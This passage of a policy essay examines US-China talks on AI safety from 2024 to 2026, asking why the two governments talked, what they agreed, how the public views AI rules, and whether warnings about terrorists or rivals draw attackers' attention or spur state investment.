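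Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and the Brookings and Tsinghua essays proposed an emergency line partly to prevent this kind of error. But a denial alone would be weak evidence, because a guilty government would send one too. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China launched a cyberattack. An innocent Chinese government could supply convincing computer logs 80% of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20% of the time. Receiving the logs should lower the Americans' estimate to 27%, and failing to get them after asking should raise it to 86%. For the line to help in this way, the governments would have to be willing to share such evidence, which may reveal how their systems work.

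According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that his aims for the next meeting were to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. These aims do not mention terrorists and criminals, the reason he gave in May.

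Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither a session of the new dialogue nor an agreement on military AI. Bessent announced such an agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders accepted that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had also agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. That is hard to reconcile with his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's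 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Announced by one | Main AI danger discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Complaints about Chinese misuse (US) and American restrictions (China) | Each other |
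| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | The two countries' own weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | A trade truce | AI as a possible area of cooperation (China) | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI | A protocol against non-state actors (US) | Criminals and terrorists, according to Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Joint prevention of misuse (China) | Incidents of any origin |
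| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new AI measure in matching terms | Humans in military decisions and joint safety rules (US) | Loss of human control |

The idea of a shared non-state enemy helped start the talks more than it shaped their results. No measure that both governments have confirmed would keep terrorists from obtaining a model, although the incident channel might help after an attack. The governments made more progress on human control, which does not require them to agree on who is a terrorist or what companies may publish. The nuclear agreements did not limit the rivals' own arsenals either, but Resolution 1540 at least required every state to pass laws against proliferation, and the AI talks have produced nothing so specific.

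### Why the two governments talked

Mythos best explains the timing. Bessent's department was already helping the 11 largest American banks repair flaws the model had exposed, so he had an immediate reason to fear criminals with similar tools. In Beijing, a think tank called the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations used Mythos in a May essay as an example of why countries have to manage AI's risks together.

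But the two governments may have feared different adversaries. Mythos belonged to an American company, and Semafor notes a report that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use it. An official in Washington could want talks out of worry that a criminal would get such a model, while an official in Beijing could want them out of worry that the American government already had it.

Trade bargaining better explains the form of the US-China talks on AI. The September session took place within the two countries' regular economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the officials who negotiate tariffs led it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a September package that also included a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal, and work on crisis communications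 between the two militaries. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to hold off new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to discuss AI would be an easy way to keep relations calm.

Trade negotiations alone do not seem to have been enough to start talks on AI, because the leaders bargained over trade in Busan without starting any. Alarm about a particular model was not necessary either, since Biden's officials went to Geneva without any such alarm. With so few meetings to compare, we can say only that the trade negotiations gave the governments a place to discuss the subject Mythos had raised.

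Bessent offered another explanation, saying he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He said Washington would set rules based on American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". Chinese state media and commentators instead said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, as Asia Times (2026) reports. Both explanations are self-serving. The American lead also cannot explain the timing, because the United States was ahead throughout the two years when the governments did not talk.

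Bessent's claim may still be a problem for the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the May summit that China would accept exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but would not be "folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. Chinese officials will find it hard to sign a protocol that Bessent presents at home as American rules for the world.

Some former American officials had a less cooperative reason to favour the talks. They value them as a source of information about China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials could learn about American weaknesses in the same way. As in Ding's model of safety warnings, each government has to reveal something about its own position to warn the other.

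### Objections and continuing accusations

American senators disagreed about the plan, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks because the United States and China are the leading innovators and face similar threats. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, had taken the danger from non-state actors seriously enough in 2023 to call for a new regulator in response to Amodei's testimony about biological weapons. But he told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

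The risk of theft depends on what the officials discuss. A method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons might reveal which questions a company's safeguards fail to catch. An alert about an attack in progress can be shared without revealing anything about how a model works. Blumenthal's objection therefore applies more strongly to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November than to the incident channel.

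According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, the US and Chinese governments both want the best models in order to compete and both fear what those models could do, but neither has a full plan for managing both the competition and the danger, even at home. Specialists who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels between the two governments. A hotline is of little use if the officials at each end have never dealt with each other, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

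The talks did not stop the accusations. The American agencies published their advisory on distillation 12 days before Bessent met He in New York. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacentres. Asked that day about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had just signed with nine other countries, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). When Bessent announced the military understanding, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead.

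Trump's officials have sometimes held back accusations for the sake of a deal. CSIS reports that in December 2025 they paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because some officials feared that punishing China would endanger the trade agreement. When asked after the Beijing summit whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, Trump said he had, and that Xi had mentioned American attacks on China. Trump added, "what they do, we do too". The administration's cyber strategy does not name China as a priority threat, although American intelligence agencies call it the most active threat. The adversary a government names in public can therefore depend on its current negotiations as well as on whom it fears.

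### What the public prefers

Officials also name adversaries to win support at home. A warning about China might make voters more willing to accept risks to stay ahead, while one about terrorists might make them more willing to accept shared rules. Testing this requires an experiment in which people read versions of a warning that differ only in the adversary named.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on a related question. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The experiment randomly varied whether each proposal favoured innovation or safety, government or company control, and national or international rules, so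 the researchers could measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

Respondents cared most about safety, choosing proposals that put it first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Their preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as large. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. A convincing warning about any kind of misuse might therefore raise support for safeguards, but this comparison between people with different views does not show that a warning would change anyone's view.

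The results by country are less encouraging for cooperation between rivals. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers judge rules by how they affect their country's competitive position. The pattern fits the idea that rivalry weakens support for shared rules, but the two countries differ from the others in many ways besides having a rival. Support for international rules was also strongest for military AI, where a hostile state is the most obvious danger, so fear of other states does not always make people want their country to act alone.

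In a June 2018 survey experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some of 2,000 American adults one of three short arguments about an AI arms race with China. One appealed to national strength, one warned that a race could lead to war, and one appealed to common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The arguments changed their answers little. On average, people mildly supported both investment and cooperation, and many saw no conflict between them.

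Neither study isolates the effect of naming a particular adversary. Lundgren and Tallberg did not name one, and Zhang and Dafoe varied the argument while keeping China as the rival. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving everyone the same account of what an AI model can do, but attributing the danger to terrorists, to China or to nobody in particular. They could then ask about shared safeguards, chip controls and faster development. They would need nearly 1,600 people for each version, or about 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions. With the American part of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample split three ways, they could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

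Even a clear result would have limits. Most people hear about China and AI from many sources over years, so a paragraph in a survey may have little effect on views they already hold. The officials who write export rules and safety orders are also not typical members of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others.

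### The attention hazard

A warning meant for voters or officials also reaches the people it warns about. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the danger that drawing attention to an idea, even a public one, makes harm more likely. A would-be attacker has thousands of possible methods to choose from and little time to study them. When experts and ministers keep mentioning one method, they tell the attacker which one to study.

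The best-known evidence comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul bought a computer that the group's leaders had used. It contained an April 1999 memo from Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who later led al-Qaeda, to its military chief, Muhammad Atef. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials.

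American officials had been expressing that concern publicly. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need to threaten a city. Al-Zawahiri did not specify in the memo which warnings he meant, but its date is consistent with these. Al-Qaeda then set aside a few thousand dollars for a weapons project and later recruited people with scientific training. One of them, Yazid Sufaat, spent months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar before the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work. The group never produced a usable biological weapon.

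The memo is unusually direct evidence, because an attacker wrote it privately and named the cause himself. But it is only one document, and its author may have cited the enemy's fear because it helped him persuade a colleague to support a project. Al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium years earlier, so it did not need American warnings to become interested in weapons of mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo had also worked on biological weapons before the warnings of the late 1990s, and its sarin attack in 1995 probably drew more attention to such weapons than any speech.

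Warnings can encourage attackers, but they also prompt defences, which can outweigh that harm. If a warning leads 20% more people to attempt an attack, the public is safer only if the resulting defences cut each attempt's chance of success by more than a sixth. A warning that leads governments to screen DNA orders might well do that, but one that frightens the public without prompting any defences would only increase the number of attackers.

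Al-Zawahiri's account suggests that the riskiest part of a warning is the claim that the weapon is easy to make. Many AI warnings about terrorists depend on that claim, so the people who give them cannot drop it. But they can leave out the specific model, pathogen and steps, which companies and governments can share privately. Silence about the general danger would protect little now, because politicians and company heads have been discussing it in public since at least 2023.

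The hazard is probably greatest for lone attackers and small groups, who have few other sources of advice. A state with its own weapons scientists already knows about biological weapons, whether or not a minister mentions them in a speech.

### Whether warnings lead states to invest

A government that hears it is behind a rival may spend more out of fear, even when it has learned nothing new about the technology. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published what he said were secret German plans for spreading germs in the London and Paris underground railways. Historians doubt that the documents were genuine, but British officials began to study the threat, and during the Second World War their scientists tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island. Germany never developed a comparable offensive programme. The approach of war gave British officials plenty of other reasons to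 act, but the case shows that a doubtful warning about a rival can contribute to a weapons programme.

For AI, the clearest known influence on China was a demonstration of what a foreign company could do, rather than a warning. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that the match had a profound effect on politicians in Beijing, who published their national AI plan the following year.

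American restrictions have also had a more visible effect than American rhetoric. According to CSIS, no H200 chips had reportedly reached China by May 2026, even though Washington had licensed some sales, because the Communist Party had restricted purchases. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to build their own supply. Chinese commentators say further controls will only push the country towards self-sufficiency. Warnings about China may therefore have influenced Chinese investment mainly through the controls they helped to justify.

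Several kinds of evidence could separate these influences. The best would be an internal Chinese document, like al-Zawahiri's memo, that cites an American essay or speech as a reason to spend money. A budget that rose after a prominent warning, but before any new restriction or impressive American model, would also help. Researchers could compare technologies that American officials talked about but did not restrict with ones they restricted quietly. If Chinese investment rose more in the first group, warnings would deserve more of the blame.

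They would also have to look at what the money bought. A government that responds to a warning by repairing its hospitals' software makes nobody less safe, but one that builds autonomous weapons or tells its companies to skip safety tests to move faster helps bring about the danger it was warned of. Published budgets seldom show which kind of response a government chose, and the internal documents that would show it may stay secret for decades. Al-Zawahiri's memo became public within three years only because his organisation had to abandon a city in a hurry.
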